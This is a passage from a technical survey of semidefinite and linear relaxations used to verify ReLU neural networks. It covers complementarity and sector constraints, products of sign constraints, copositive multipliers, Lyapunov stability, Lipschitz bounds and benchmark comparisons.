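The linear relaxation does well only on the network trained for it. The researchers attribute this to how many neurons can switch between on and off, because the linear relaxation is tight when neurons stay on or stay off. On a typical image, about 20% of the hidden neurons in that network could switch, compared with 75% in the network trained with a gradient penalty. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image, and the linear program took about 5.

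### Adding linear cuts

Either relaxation can give the tighter bound, so an obvious step is to use both. The chord is a linear inequality in x and y, so it can be added to the moment relaxation as a constraint on G, usually called a cut. Batten and colleagues did this in 2021 in LayerSDP. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, describe LayerSDP as the tightest method of its kind at the time.

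LayerSDP also replaces the single large matrix G with a smaller one for each pair of neighbouring layers and requires these matrices to agree where they overlap. According to Lan and colleagues, this change alone saves computation without changing the bound, so the tighter bound comes from the cuts. In the example with weights ⅓ and 1, adding the chords lowers the bound from 7/6 to the true value of 1. In the example with u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂, the chords don't change the bound, because the solution that attains 2.41ε already lies below both of them.

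With the chord added, the region for one neuron is the convex hull of the ReLU graph on any interval. Further cuts can then help only through the way that neurons interact. LayerSDP still left considerable gaps on large networks, so Lan and colleagues added cuts of a second type. The quadratic form in a neuron's complementarity equality has at most one negative eigenvalue. Let t be the combination of variables given by its eigenvector, and suppose that t lies between p and q. The relaxation loses accuracy when E[t²] is much larger than the square of the mean of t, and the new cut limits this with

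E[t²] ≤ (p + q)E[t] − pq,

which has the same form as the constraint for the input box. They prove that their relaxation with these cuts is at least as tight as LayerSDP. They then combine it with branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and can in principle close the gap completely. In their experiments the method verified more images than the baselines did, at what they call an acceptable computational overhead.

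Ma and Sojoudi had earlier used inequalities of this form differently, dividing the range of t into pieces and using a separate line on each. The separate lines follow the parabola t² more closely, but a solution has to satisfy the line for only one piece, so the constraint is no longer convex and is harder to handle.

### Why λ cannot be negative in a feed-forward certificate

The equality and the sector condition gave the same region for one neuron. The certificate implies that the same is true for whole networks.

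Take a feed-forward network of any depth and a linear safety condition cᵀf(u) ≤ d, and leave out the constraints on pairs of neurons. The certificate needs

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0.

A negative semidefinite matrix cannot have a positive diagonal entry, so the coefficient of yᵢ² in its quadratic form, which is the diagonal entry for neuron output yᵢ, must be zero or negative.

- M_in contains only the network's inputs and the constant, so it contributes nothing.
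- M_out is linear in the outputs of the last layer, so it contributes nothing either.
- In M_mid, the neuron's own term 2λᵢyᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) contributes −2λᵢ. Its input xᵢ depends on the layer before and does not contain yᵢ. A neuron j in the next layer has yᵢ in its input, but there yᵢ is multiplied by yⱼ and never by itself. The sign constraints are linear.

The entry is therefore −2λᵢ, and the matrix inequality forces λᵢ ≥ 0.

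The equality differs from the sector condition only in allowing negative λ. If no valid certificate has a negative λ, replacing the equality with the sector inequality leaves the set of certificates unchanged. All the improvement over a pure sector certificate then comes from the sign constraints, through their multipliers ν and η. Adding the chord as a cut does not affect the argument, because the chord is also linear.

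The same result follows from the moment relaxation. If G satisfies the sector version, we can raise the entry G[yᵢ²] until the equality holds. G stays positive semidefinite because we only add to its diagonal, no other constraint contains this entry, and the objective does not change. This is the earlier noise argument applied to each neuron in turn, and it also covers cases in which the two programs have different optimal values.

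The earlier two-neuron network from *E-Globe*, whose output f truly ranges from −2.9 to 1.1, gives a numerical example.

| Description used in the relaxation | Lower bound on f | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| Sector condition | −5.9 | 2.1 |
| Complementarity equality alone | −5.9 | 2.1 |
| Sector condition with the sign constraints | −2.9 | 1.1 |
| Exact description | −2.9 | 1.1 |

A verifier of this kind can therefore impose λ ≥ 0 from the start without loosening the bound. If a sector-based verifier gives bounds that are too loose, the constraints to add are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Changing the inequality to an equality would not tighten the bounds by itself.

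### Pairs of neurons

The argument no longer holds if the certificate includes the slope constraints on pairs of neurons, whose multipliers make up the matrix T. Its diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ is the sum of the multipliers of all pairs that include neuron i. For pairs within one layer, the coefficient of yᵢ² becomes −2(λᵢ + Tᵢᵢ). This coefficient must be nonpositive, which requires only that λᵢ ≥ −Tᵢᵢ. A pair in neighbouring layers adds a term that depends on the weight connecting the two neurons.

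A negative λ can then make a large difference. Consider one input u between −1 and 1 and two neurons,

x₁ = u,  x₂ = 2u,  f = y₂ − 2y₁.

Since ReLU(2u) = 2ReLU(u), the output is always zero. Without the pair constraint, the best upper bound on f is 1, with either description of the equality. To see that a pair constraint with λ ≥ 0 cannot do better than ½, let U be −1 or 1 with equal probability, Y₁ = 0 and Y₂ = (U + 1)/2. The averages satisfy the sector conditions, the sign constraints and the pair constraint, and the mean of f is ½. (A bound of ½ is in fact provable.)

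With λ of either sign, we can use the identity

(y₂ − y₁)(u − (y₂ − y₁)) + y₁(u − y₁) − ½y₂(2u − y₂) = −½(y₂ − 2y₁)².

The first term on the left is the pair constraint, which is nonnegative for ReLU, and the other two terms are zero. The right-hand side is therefore at least zero, which is possible only if y₂ = 2y₁. The multipliers are λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = −½ and 1 for the pair, so T₂₂ = 1 and λ₂ is within its limit. Scaling all three multipliers by 1/(2d) proves f ≤ d for any positive d. They grow without limit as d approaches zero, so a solver would return a tiny positive number instead of zero.

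The noise argument fails here. In the solution with f = ½, E[Y₂²] is ½ and E[X₂Y₂] is 1, so the equality does not hold. Adding noise to Y₂ alone would restore it, but would also increase E[(Y₂ − Y₁)²], which the pair constraint does not allow.

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* keeps the restriction λ ≥ 0 when it includes pair constraints, so the bound from that version would stop at ½. The restriction does not affect the paper's exactness theorems, because they leave out the pair constraints. It is unclear how often the difference matters in trained networks. Two neurons with proportional inputs are an artificial case, and Fazlyab and colleagues saw no visible benefit from pair constraints within a layer.

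The whole block of M for the neuron outputs must be negative semidefinite, not only its diagonal. For one hidden layer and a linear safety condition, this block is −2(diag(λ) + T), so diag(λ) + T must be positive semidefinite in every valid certificate. The same requirement in the companion paper by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas therefore excludes no valid certificate in this setting.

### Output bounds and quadratic specifications

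Known bounds on a neuron's output also relax the condition on λ. Fazlyab and colleagues include such bounds with a multiplier Dᵢ ≥ 0, which contributes −2Dᵢ to the coefficient of yᵢ², so the diagonal requires only λᵢ ≥ −Dᵢ. In the moment relaxation, these bounds limit E[Yᵢ²] from above, and the added noise might push it past that limit.

In the last hidden layer, the extra freedom of the sector inequality still does not change the bound if the sign constraints are present. We can replace part of the variation in Yᵢ with independent noise of the same variance, rather than adding noise to it. This keeps E[Yᵢ²] fixed and lowers E[XᵢYᵢ] towards the product of the means, xᵢyᵢ. The sign constraints give xᵢyᵢ ≤ yᵢ² ≤ E[Yᵢ²], so the equality holds once we replace enough of the variation. In earlier layers, this change would disturb the inputs of the next layer, so the equality could give a tighter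 bound than the sector inequality. This may happen in the multi-layer relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, which has output bounds in those layers.

The last exception concerns the safety condition. Suppose f = Σ Vᵢyᵢ + a and the claim is f² ≥ β, for instance because a detector's response must have at least a certain size. The certificate then contains β − f², which after the usual factor of 2 contributes −2Vᵢ² to the diagonal, so λᵢ can be as low as −Vᵢ². The proof for ReLU(x) − x/2 reached this limit, with V = 1 and λ = −1. For the opposite claim, f² ≤ β, the contribution is +2Vᵢ², so λᵢ must be at least Vᵢ². Proofs that an output stays small therefore use the equality only in the direction that the sector condition already provides.

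## Stability and gain proofs, where linear constraints drop out

We rely mostly on the linear constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x to bound the output of a feed-forward network. In a stability proof with a quadratic Lyapunov function, they help only after we multiply sign constraints from different neurons, or from different times, to obtain quadratic constraints.

### Why the linear terms cancel

Take a loop in discrete time without biases,

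s⁺ = As + By,  x = Cs,  y = max(0, x),

where s⁺ is the state one step after s. The usual proof of stability looks for a positive definite matrix P such that the Lyapunov function V(s) = sᵀPs decreases at every step. With the S-procedure, we look for P and multipliers such that

V(s⁺) − V(s) + 2Σ λᵢyᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) + Σ νᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) + Σ ηᵢyᵢ < 0

for every (s, y) other than zero. The added terms are nonnegative on the ReLU graph, so V must decrease there.

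The inequality has to hold at (−s, −y) as well as at (s, y). Averaging the two inequalities leaves the quadratic terms unchanged and cancels the linear terms. The same P and λ therefore still work with ν = η = 0, so the sign constraints never help. The remaining certificate is homogeneous, containing only squares and products of signals.

Gain proofs have the same structure. Suppose a disturbance w enters the loop and we measure an output v. To show that the total of |v|² over time is at most γ² times the total of |w|², we look for a V with

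V(s⁺) − V(s) + |v|² − γ²|w|² ≤ 0

at every step. If the loop starts at s = 0 and we add up these inequalities, the values of V cancel except for the last one, which is nonnegative, and the bound follows. A change of sign in every signal leaves this inequality unchanged too, so the averaging argument applies. It also applies to the claim f² ≤ β for a network without biases and with inputs between −1 and 1. It does not apply to cᵀf(u) ≤ d, because the left-hand side changes sign with the signals. This is why the sign constraints could improve output bounds.

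Homogeneous certificates are a natural choice for a loop without biases, because multiplying its starting state by a positive number scales the whole trajectory by the same factor. Nishinaka and colleagues use this property to prove that local and global stability are equivalent for such loops in continuous time. The property holds only for positive factors, whereas a quadratic form also takes the same value at a point and its negative. The averaging argument discards the difference between ReLU and its reflection.

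### The equality adds nothing for single neurons

Without the sign constraints, the only remaining difference between the exact description and the sector condition is that λ may be negative. To see whether that helps, look at the coefficient of yᵢ² in the inequality for V. It is

bᵢᵀPbᵢ − 2λᵢ,

where bᵢ is the column of B that multiplies yᵢ. The coefficient must be negative, so λᵢ has to be greater than bᵢᵀPbᵢ/2, which is positive unless the neuron has no effect on the state. Every valid certificate is therefore already a sector certificate.

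In a gain proof, the |v|² term can only increase this coefficient and so force λᵢ higher. In continuous time, V changes at the rate 2sᵀP(As + By), which contains no yᵢ² term, so the coefficient is −2λᵢ and λᵢ must again be positive.

Numerical results agree with this. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested the one-neuron loop from the discussion of slope restrictions, which is stable for every α ≥ 0. Using constraints that cover a single time step, it proved stability only up to α = 0.6516, whether the constraints were specific to ReLU or held for every slope-restricted function.

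### All the quadratic forms that a single ReLU satisfies

One might hope that some other quadratic constraint on a single neuron does better. A general form in x and y is

ax² + 2bxy + cy².

On the ReLU graph, y is 0 for negative x and equals x for positive x. The form is ax² on the first branch and (a + 2b + c)x² on the second, so it is nonnegative for ReLU exactly when

a ≥ 0 and a + 2b + c ≥ 0.

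Under the sector condition, y = kx for any k between 0 and 1, and the requirement becomes

a + 2bk + ck² ≥ 0 for every k in [0, 1].

The two conditions for ReLU are the cases k = 0 and k = 1 of y = kx. Some forms satisfy both conditions but fail for values of k in between. For example, y² − xy is zero on the ReLU graph but equals −x²/4 at k = ½.

Such forms cannot help in the stability proof above, where c must be negative to outweigh the positive coefficient of y² from V(s⁺). When c is negative, a + 2bk + ck² is concave in k, so if it is nonnegative at k = 0 and k = 1, it is nonnegative for every k between them. Any ReLU-valid form that can help in the proof is therefore also valid for the sector condition.

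There is a further limitation. Since k = 0 and k = 1 satisfy every ReLU-valid form, so does any rule that switches between y = 0 and y = x from one step to the next. A small example shows what this costs:

s⁺ = 0.5s − 2·ReLU(s).

A positive s becomes −1.5s, and a negative s is halved. The state is zero or negative after one step and halves at each later step. But if we replace ReLU(s) by s, the loop becomes s⁺ = −1.5s and grows without limit. Since y = s satisfies every quadratic form that ReLU satisfies, we cannot prove this loop stable using only quadratic forms in x and y at a single time step, even if we include the complementarity equality.

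### Products of sign constraints

With two or more neurons, we can multiply the sign constraints of one neuron by those of another:

yᵢyⱼ ≥ 0,  (yᵢ − xᵢ)(yⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0,  yᵢ(yⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0.

Each is a product of two nonnegative numbers. Flipping the sign of every signal leaves these products unchanged, so they remain after the averaging that removed the linear constraints.

The first product excludes every common gain k > 0. The second also excludes k = 0, because (yᵢ − xᵢ)(yⱼ − xⱼ) = (1 − k)²xᵢxⱼ is negative for every k < 1 when the inputs have opposite signs.

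For one neuron, the only product of the sign constraints y ≥ 0 and y − x ≥ 0 that is not a square is y(y − x) ≥ 0. This is the half of the complementarity equality y(y − x) = 0 that the sector condition lacks, so once we allow such products, the equality and the sector condition give the same constraints.

### A loop with two ReLUs, worked by hand

Consider the loop

s⁺ = 1.5s − ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s).

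Since ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, the loop reduces to s⁺ = 0.5s, which is stable. Replacing both ReLUs with zero gains gives s⁺ = 1.5s, which is unstable. Zero gains satisfy the sector condition, the complementarity equality and every slope constraint, so none of these can prove stability.

To prove it from the products, write y₁ = ReLU(s) and y₂ = ReLU(−s), with inputs x₁ = s and x₂ = −s, and let

d = y₁ − y₂ − s.

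For ReLU, d is zero. To derive this from quadratic constraints, expand both sides of

d² = y₁(y₁ − s) + y₂(y₂ + s) − (y₁ − s)(y₂ + s) − y₁y₂.

Both sides expand to y₁² + y₂² + s² − 2y₁y₂ − 2y₁s + 2y₂s. On the right, y₁(y₁ − s) and y₂(y₂ + s) are zero by complementarity. Each of the other two terms is the negative of a product of two quantities that the sign constraints make nonnegative, so d² ≤ 0.

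The state equation is s⁺ = 1.5s − (y₁ − y₂) = 0.5s − d. Because (s/2 + d)² ≥ 0, we have −sd ≤ s²/4 + d², and therefore

(s⁺)² = s²/4 − sd + d² ≤ ½s² + 2d² ≤ ½s².

So V(s) = s² at least halves at every step, which proves stability. In S-procedure terms, the multiplier is 2 on each of the two products and 2 on each sector expression yᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ). (A solver that insists on a strict inequality for all nonzero s, y₁ and y₂ can raise the last two slightly.)

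The proof uses only one direction of complementarity, yᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0, which the sector condition implies. The proof also needs the product constraint (y₁ − s)(y₂ + s) ≥ 0, because the zero function satisfies all the other constraints.

### Copositive multipliers

Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, put all these products into one matrix. For n neurons, stack the quantities that the sign constraints make nonnegative into a vector with 2n entries,

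r = (y − x, y).

If Q is copositive, then rᵀQr ≥ 0 for every ReLU layer, because r has nonnegative entries and a copositive form is nonnegative on all such vectors. If Q is positive semidefinite, the inequality holds for every real vector r, so it carries no information about ReLU. The simplest useful Q has equal positive entries in positions (i, j) and (j, i) and zeros elsewhere, which gives rᵢrⱼ ≥ 0 up to a positive factor.

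Checking copositivity is hard for large matrices, so in computations Ebihara and colleagues take Q = S + N, where S is positive semidefinite and N has no negative entries. We can delete S, because it only adds a nonnegative quantity to an expression that has to stay negative. N contributes a weighted sum of the products rᵢrⱼ, so in practice a copositive multiplier of this kind is a list of weights on products of sign constraints. Nishinaka and colleagues use nonnegative matrices from the start and add a free multiplier for each complementarity equality.

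Ebihara and colleagues tested this on a recurrent network with six ReLUs, whose outputs feed back into its inputs at the next time step. They varied two of the feedback weights over a grid, adding a number a between −2 and 2 to one and setting the other to b, between −10 and 10, and recorded for which combinations each method could prove the network stable.

Their strongest conventional test combined the slope-based Zames–Falb constraints with forms that hold for every independent choice of gains in [0, 1]. Adding copositive multipliers enlarged the region where stability could be proved. They also tried a much simpler test, which bounds the gain of the loop and uses the constraints yᵢyⱼ ≥ 0 but no Zames–Falb constraints. It covered a much smaller region than the conventional test, but it succeeded at a = 1.0, b = 1.4, where the conventional test failed, because the conventional constraints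 don't capture the nonnegativity of the outputs.

The results appear as regions in plots, so they give no overall figure for the improvement.

### The complete set of quadratic constraints

The products were devised by hand, so there could be better constraints. In their paper on the complete set, Vahedi Noori and colleagues characterise every quadratic-form constraint on x and y that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies.

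With tᵢ = |xᵢ|, a neuron that is on has xᵢ = yᵢ = tᵢ, and one that is off has xᵢ = −tᵢ and yᵢ = 0. For a fixed on–off pattern, substituting these values turns the quadratic form into tᵀM̂t, where the matrix M̂ depends on the pattern. The entries of t can be any nonnegative numbers, so the form is nonnegative for that pattern exactly when M̂ is copositive. The form is therefore valid for the layer if and only if all 2ⁿ matrices, one for each pattern, are copositive.

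For one neuron, the two matrices are the single numbers a and a + 2b + c, and we recover the conditions found earlier.

The sector condition leads to a similar test. Suppose the coefficient of every yᵢ² is zero or negative, as the stability proof above requires. The form is then concave in each gain, so its smallest value over the sector occurs when every gain is 0 or 1. With the gains fixed, the inputs can still have any signs, so t can be any vector. The form is therefore valid for the sector condition exactly when the same 2ⁿ matrices are positive semidefinite.

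In these proofs, using the exact description of ReLU instead of the sector condition replaces "positive semidefinite" with "copositive". The two conditions are equivalent for a 1 × 1 matrix, which is why nothing changed for a single neuron, but they differ for larger matrices. For example, when both neurons are on, the form yᵢyⱼ becomes tᵢtⱼ, which is nonnegative for nonnegative t but not for all t.

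### Only ReLU and the flipped ReLU remain

A quadratic form has the same value at (x, y) and (−x, −y), so the flipped ReLU, min(0, x), satisfies every quadratic-form constraint that ReLU satisfies. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that ReLU and the flipped ReLU are the only functions that satisfy the complete set of these constraints.

Suppose y satisfies the constraints already introduced for a single input vector x. Complementarity makes each yᵢ either 0 or xᵢ. The products of sign constraints prevent any two entries of r = (y − x, y) from having opposite signs, so the entries are all nonnegative or all nonpositive. If they are nonnegative, then y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, which gives ReLU. If they are nonpositive, then y ≤ 0 and y ≤ x, which gives the flipped ReLU.

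This leaves two possible outputs for each x, but a function could still equal ReLU at some inputs and the flipped ReLU at others. The published proof rules this out by comparing two distinct neurons i and j, assuming each output depends only on its own input. If neuron i matches ReLU at one nonzero input, then neuron j must match ReLU at every input, and therefore so must neuron i.

Both conditions are necessary, although the theorem does not state them. With a single neuron, y = x follows ReLU for positive x and the flipped ReLU for negative x, and it satisfies every valid form. With several neurons, a function that applies ReLU to the whole vector when x₁ > 5 and the flipped ReLU otherwise also satisfies every valid form, but its second neuron's output depends on the first neuron's input.

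The constraints still allow the flipped ReLU, but this alone does not affect stability. If s(t) is a trajectory of the ReLU loop, then −s(t) is a trajectory of the loop with flipped ReLUs, so one loop is stable exactly when the other is. However, constraints that cover a single time step also allow the whole layer to switch between ReLU and the flipped ReLU from one step to the next, and a certificate built from them has to cover every such sequence. In the example s⁺ = 0.5s − 2·ReLU(s), one of these sequences is the unstable replacement y = s.

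### Slope constraints become redundant

The pairwise slope constraint and the larger Zames–Falb family add nothing once the products are included. In the form yᵀQ(x − y) ≥ 0, the off-diagonal entries of Q are zero or negative. Separating the diagonal from the rest gives

yᵀQ(x − y) = Σ Qᵢᵢyᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) + Σ (−Qᵢⱼ)yᵢ(yⱼ − xⱼ),

where the second sum runs over i ≠ j. The first sum consists of complementarity terms, and the second is a sum of products of sign constraints with nonnegative weights. The S-procedure could have used these same terms without the slope constraint. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove this as a theorem about the sets of matrices, and in their numerical test the curves with and without the slope constraints coincide.

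The products are also more flexible than the Zames–Falb family, which requires the rows and columns of Q to have nonnegative sums. The decomposition above does not use that condition.

### How much the complete set adds to the products

Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared the complete set with the smaller set of complementarity equalities and copositive multipliers. They tested both on a loop with four ReLUs, scaling the ReLUs' effect on the rest of the loop by a factor α. They could prove stability for α up to about 0.70 with the smaller set and up to about 1.10 with the complete set.

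They also bounded the gain from disturbance to output for twenty values of α between 0 and 0.6. At α = 0, which removes the ReLUs, the gain is 39.8, and both methods return this value. For larger α, the bound from the complete set is lower than the bound from the smaller set. The twenty bounds took 22.1 seconds to compute with the complete set and 17.5 seconds with the smaller one. However, the complete set requires 2ⁿ copositivity conditions, which limits it to small n.

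The paper takes these results as an indication that the complete set contains constraints that the smaller one lacks, but the difference probably has another cause. If a form is strictly positive on the ReLU graph except at zero, we can add J·Σ yᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) to it, with J positive. This sum is zero on the graph and positive at every other point where all the entries of r are nonnegative. For large enough J, the total is therefore nonnegative for every nonnegative r, so it comes from a copositive Q. The original form is then a copositive multiplier plus J times the sum of the sector expressions yᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ).

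Because the stability condition is a strict inequality, any valid form that satisfies it can be made slightly larger, so that it is strictly positive on the graph, and still satisfy the condition. With an exact test for copositivity, the two sets would therefore prove stability for the same values of α.

The programs replaced copositive matrices with sums S + N, which is exact only for matrices up to 4 × 4. In this example, the complete set needs sixteen 4 × 4 matrices, while the smaller set needs one 8 × 8 matrix. The step from 0.70 to 1.10 therefore comes from this approximation, not from a property of ReLU that the products leave out.

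By the same reasoning, the sector condition and copositive multipliers are together enough for any proof of this kind. As in the feed-forward case, the improvement over the sector condition comes from the sign constraints.

### Products across time

A loop with only one ReLU has no second neuron to multiply with, but it has the same neuron at other times. Return to s⁺ = 0.5s − 2y with y = ReLU(s), and write y′ = ReLU(s⁺) for the output one step later. We can rewrite the state equation as

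s⁺ = −1.5y − 0.5(y − s).

Multiplying by y′ gives

y′s⁺ = −1.5yy′ − 0.5(y − s)y′ ≤ 0,

because yy′ and (y − s)y′ are products of sign constraints at different times. The sector condition at the later step says that (y′)² ≤ y′s⁺, so y′ = 0. The state after two steps is then

s⁺⁺ = 0.5s⁺ = −0.75y − 0.25(y − s).

Since s = y − (y − s) and y(y − s) = 0, we get s² = y² + (y − s)² and

(s⁺⁺)² = (9/16)y² + (1/16)(y − s)² ≤ (9/16)s².

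The function V(s) = s² therefore decreases over every two steps, although it can increase over one. The gain y = s no longer satisfies the constraints, because it gives s⁺ = −1.5s, which makes yy′ negative.

*Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* uses lifting, one of two ways to automate such proofs. Lifting treats N consecutive time steps as a single step of a larger system. One ReLU becomes N ReLUs, all their sign constraints can be multiplied together, and V only has to decrease over N steps.

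In their 2025 paper on integral quadratic constraints, Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead store the neuron's previous N inputs and outputs and add products of current and past values at every step. The weight on each product depends only on the time between the two values. This needs 4N + 3 multipliers, and V can depend on both the state and the stored values.

Both papers use the one-neuron loop that we proved stable for every α ≥ 0. The table gives the largest α for which each method could prove stability. We count the time steps that the products span, so N stored values correspond to N + 1 steps.

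| Time steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope constraints, lifted | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.807 | 0.848 | 0.864 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| ReLU products, lifted | 0.652 | 0.652 | 1.17 | 2.22 | 4.30 | 33.5 | 181.5 |
| ReLU products, stored values | – | 0.650 | 1.46 | 169.7 | 221.2 | – | – |

At one step the lifted methods agree, as they must for a single neuron. From three steps on, the ReLU products exceed 1.087, the limit that the linear gain y = x sets for every slope-based method. With stored values, the products get nearly as far in four steps as the lifted version does in twelve. The researchers have not explained this advantage and leave the relationship between the two approaches to future work.

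The true limit on α is infinite, so even the value of 221 reflects a limitation of the method. It is still a large improvement for little extra computing time. With twelve lifted steps, the whole search for α took 5.3 seconds with the ReLU products and 4.3 seconds with the slope constraints.

With two ReLUs in the loop, products are available at a single time step and help immediately. The lifting paper bounds the gain from disturbance to output for such a loop with four state variables.

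| Time steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope constraints | 34.4 | 13.5 | 7.99 | 5.84 | 4.81 | 4.26 |
| ReLU products | 7.56 | 5.53 | 3.93 | 3.47 | 3.25 | 3.13 |

At one step, the products reduce the bound by a factor of more than four. This advantage shrinks with more steps, because comparing values at different times also tightens the bound from the slope constraints. The slope-constraint bound takes five steps to fall below the two-step bound from the products, and both bounds are still falling at six steps.

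### Products in the circle and Popov criteria

Richardson and colleagues add the products yᵢyⱼ ≥ 0 and yᵢ(yⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0 to two classical tests for continuous-time loops, but leave out (yᵢ − xᵢ)(yⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0. The zero function satisfies both inequalities they use, so their method can succeed only if the loop is stable with every neuron off, which they assume anyway.

The circle criterion uses V(s) = sᵀPs. The Popov criterion adds a weighted integral of each activation function, from 0 to the neuron's input. For ReLU, twice this integral is yᵢ², so the Lyapunov function becomes

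V = sᵀPs + Σ Λᵢyᵢ², with Λᵢ ≥ 0.

This function can take a different quadratic form for each on–off pattern, and the certificate is still homogeneous.

In a Popov-type proof, the earlier argument about the sign of λ changes. The rate of change of Λᵢyᵢ² is 2Λᵢyᵢ times the rate of change of xᵢ, which can itself contain yᵢ. The coefficient of yᵢ² then requires only λᵢ > Λᵢ(CB)ᵢᵢ, so λᵢ can be negative if (CB)ᵢᵢ is. The equality might therefore add something to the sector condition. The published comparison always adds the free λ and the products together, so it does not show whether the free λ helps on its own.

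Richardson and colleagues compare methods using the largest factor α by which they can multiply the ReLU outputs and still prove stability. The table gives five of their eight examples. The version of the Popov criterion with products is the simpler of the two they propose.

| Example | ReLUs | Circle | Circle with products | Popov | Popov with products | Zames–Falb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
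| 1 | 3 | 20.9 | 39.5 | 434 | 9,990 | 436 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.524 | 0.682 | 0.524 | 0.682 | 0.553 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0813 | 0.0814 | 0.0824 | 0.0830 | 0.0845 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.195 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.505 | 0.279 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.0966 | 0.123 | 0.0968 | 0.146 | 0.104 |

In example 6, adding the products doubles the circle criterion's limit and multiplies the Popov criterion's by about 2.6. The Popov version with products uses 57 decision variables, compared with 129 for the Zames–Falb method, and proves a limit almost twice as large. In all eight examples except example 5, it does at least as well as every existing criterion in the comparison.

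In example 5, the Zames–Falb method performs slightly better. This is consistent with the redundancy of slope constraints, which applies to constraints at a single time. The Zames–Falb method used in the comparison is dynamic and relates values at different times, which the products here do not do.

The improvement varies widely. It is negligible in example 2, where the limit rises from 89.90 to 89.91, and zero in the positive system, where the linear gain y = x already sets the limit. None of the examples has more than five ReLUs, so they are weak evidence of how the methods perform on controllers with hundreds of neurons.

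### Lipschitz bounds

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. To bound it, one compares two inputs using the differences Δx and Δy at each neuron. The biases cancel in these differences, and the certificate is homogeneous.

ReLU has no advantage over the sector when a constraint involves only the differences Δx and Δy between two inputs and their outputs. If a neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0.5, then Δx = 2 and Δy = 0.5. Shifting both inputs by the same amount leaves Δx unchanged but can produce any Δy between 0 and Δx, independently for each neuron. Any constraint on these differences that holds for ReLU therefore also holds for every choice of gains between 0 and 1.

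Vahedi Noori and colleagues also derive the complete set of quadratic constraints for differences. They test it on a network with three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs. The complete set gives a Lipschitz bound of 1.1817, compared with 1.2528 from the standard method, LipSDP, which uses one nonnegative multiplier per neuron. The largest ratio they found among ten million sampled pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the new bound is correct to the digits shown. Computing it took 3.6 seconds, compared with 0.3 for LipSDP.

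This improvement comes from constraints that couple several neurons, not from a more exact description of ReLU. These constraints hold for any activation function with slope between 0 and 1.

### Proving that a loop is unstable

When the search for V and the multipliers fails, the loop may still be stable. Nishinaka and colleagues show how the dual problem can sometimes determine whether it is. They work in continuous time, with ds/dt = As + By and neuron inputs x = Cs + Dy.

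In one example with two state variables and five ReLUs, the products of sign constraints prove that the loop is stable, but the Zames–Falb constraints at a single time do not. In another example of the same size, with D = 0, neither set of constraints proves stability, and the solver returns a dual solution, a nonzero positive semidefinite matrix H that plays the same role as G in the moment relaxation. Its entries are averages of products of the entries of (s, y), and these averages satisfy the complementarity equalities and the products of sign constraints.

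If H has rank one, it equals hhᵀ for a single vector h = (s₀, y₀). The constraints on H then say that y₀ is the ReLU output for the state s₀, after a change of sign in h if necessary. They also imply that

As₀ + By₀ = μs₀

for some μ ≥ 0. The loop therefore moves the state straight away from the origin, or leaves it where it is. Because ReLU scales with positive factors, the trajectory that starts at s₀ is s₀ multiplied by e^(μt), which never converges to zero.

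In the example, H has rank one, with s₀ = (−0.628, −0.778) and μ = 0.104. Along the trajectory from s₀, only the second of the five neurons is on. The state doubles about every 6.7 units of time, so the failed search has produced a starting state that proves the loop unstable.

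## Why an exact description still gives inexact bounds

The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0 describe ReLU exactly, but a semidefinite program built from them can still give a bound above the network's true maximum. This difference, called the relaxation gap, arises when we replace the network problem with a convex one.

### Where the loss occurs

For the earlier neuron with an input x between −5 and 1, the moment relaxation gives the bound 9/8, although the output never exceeds 1. The matrix G that attains this value is an average over two points:

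(x, y) = (1, 3/2) with probability 7/8, and (−5, −3/2) with probability 1/8.

Neither point is on the ReLU graph, but on average they satisfy every constraint of the relaxation. The mean input is 1/4 and the mean output is 9/8, so both sign constraints hold. The means of y² and xy are both 9/4, so the complementarity equality holds. The mean of x² is 4, the most the input interval allows. The errors at the two points cancel, but they could not have done so under the rank-one condition that the relaxation drops.

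The certificate has a matching weakness. The S-procedure adds up the constraints with constant multipliers, and no such sum proves y ≤ 1 here. A proof does exist if we may multiply two of the constraints. Since y ≥ 0 and x ≤ 1, the product y(1 − x) is nonnegative, and

1 − y = (1 − y)² + y(1 − x) + y(x − y).

The last term is zero for ReLU, so the right-hand side is nonnegative. If we add y(1 − x) ≥ 0 as a separate constraint, we can find this proof with the S-procedure. The two-point average violates the new constraint, because y(1 − x) has mean −9/8.

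Like the slope constraints on pairs of neurons, this product excludes no further input–output pairs but can still tighten the bound.

### A benchmark from 2019

Fazlyab and colleagues measured the gap on random networks with 10 inputs, one output and one to five hidden layers. They generated 100 networks for each depth and let each input vary between 0.8 and 1.2. The table gives the average upper bound on the output. Integer programming finds the true maximum, but they report no results from it beyond two layers.

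| Hidden layers | Integer programming | DeepSDP | Moment relaxation (2018) | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
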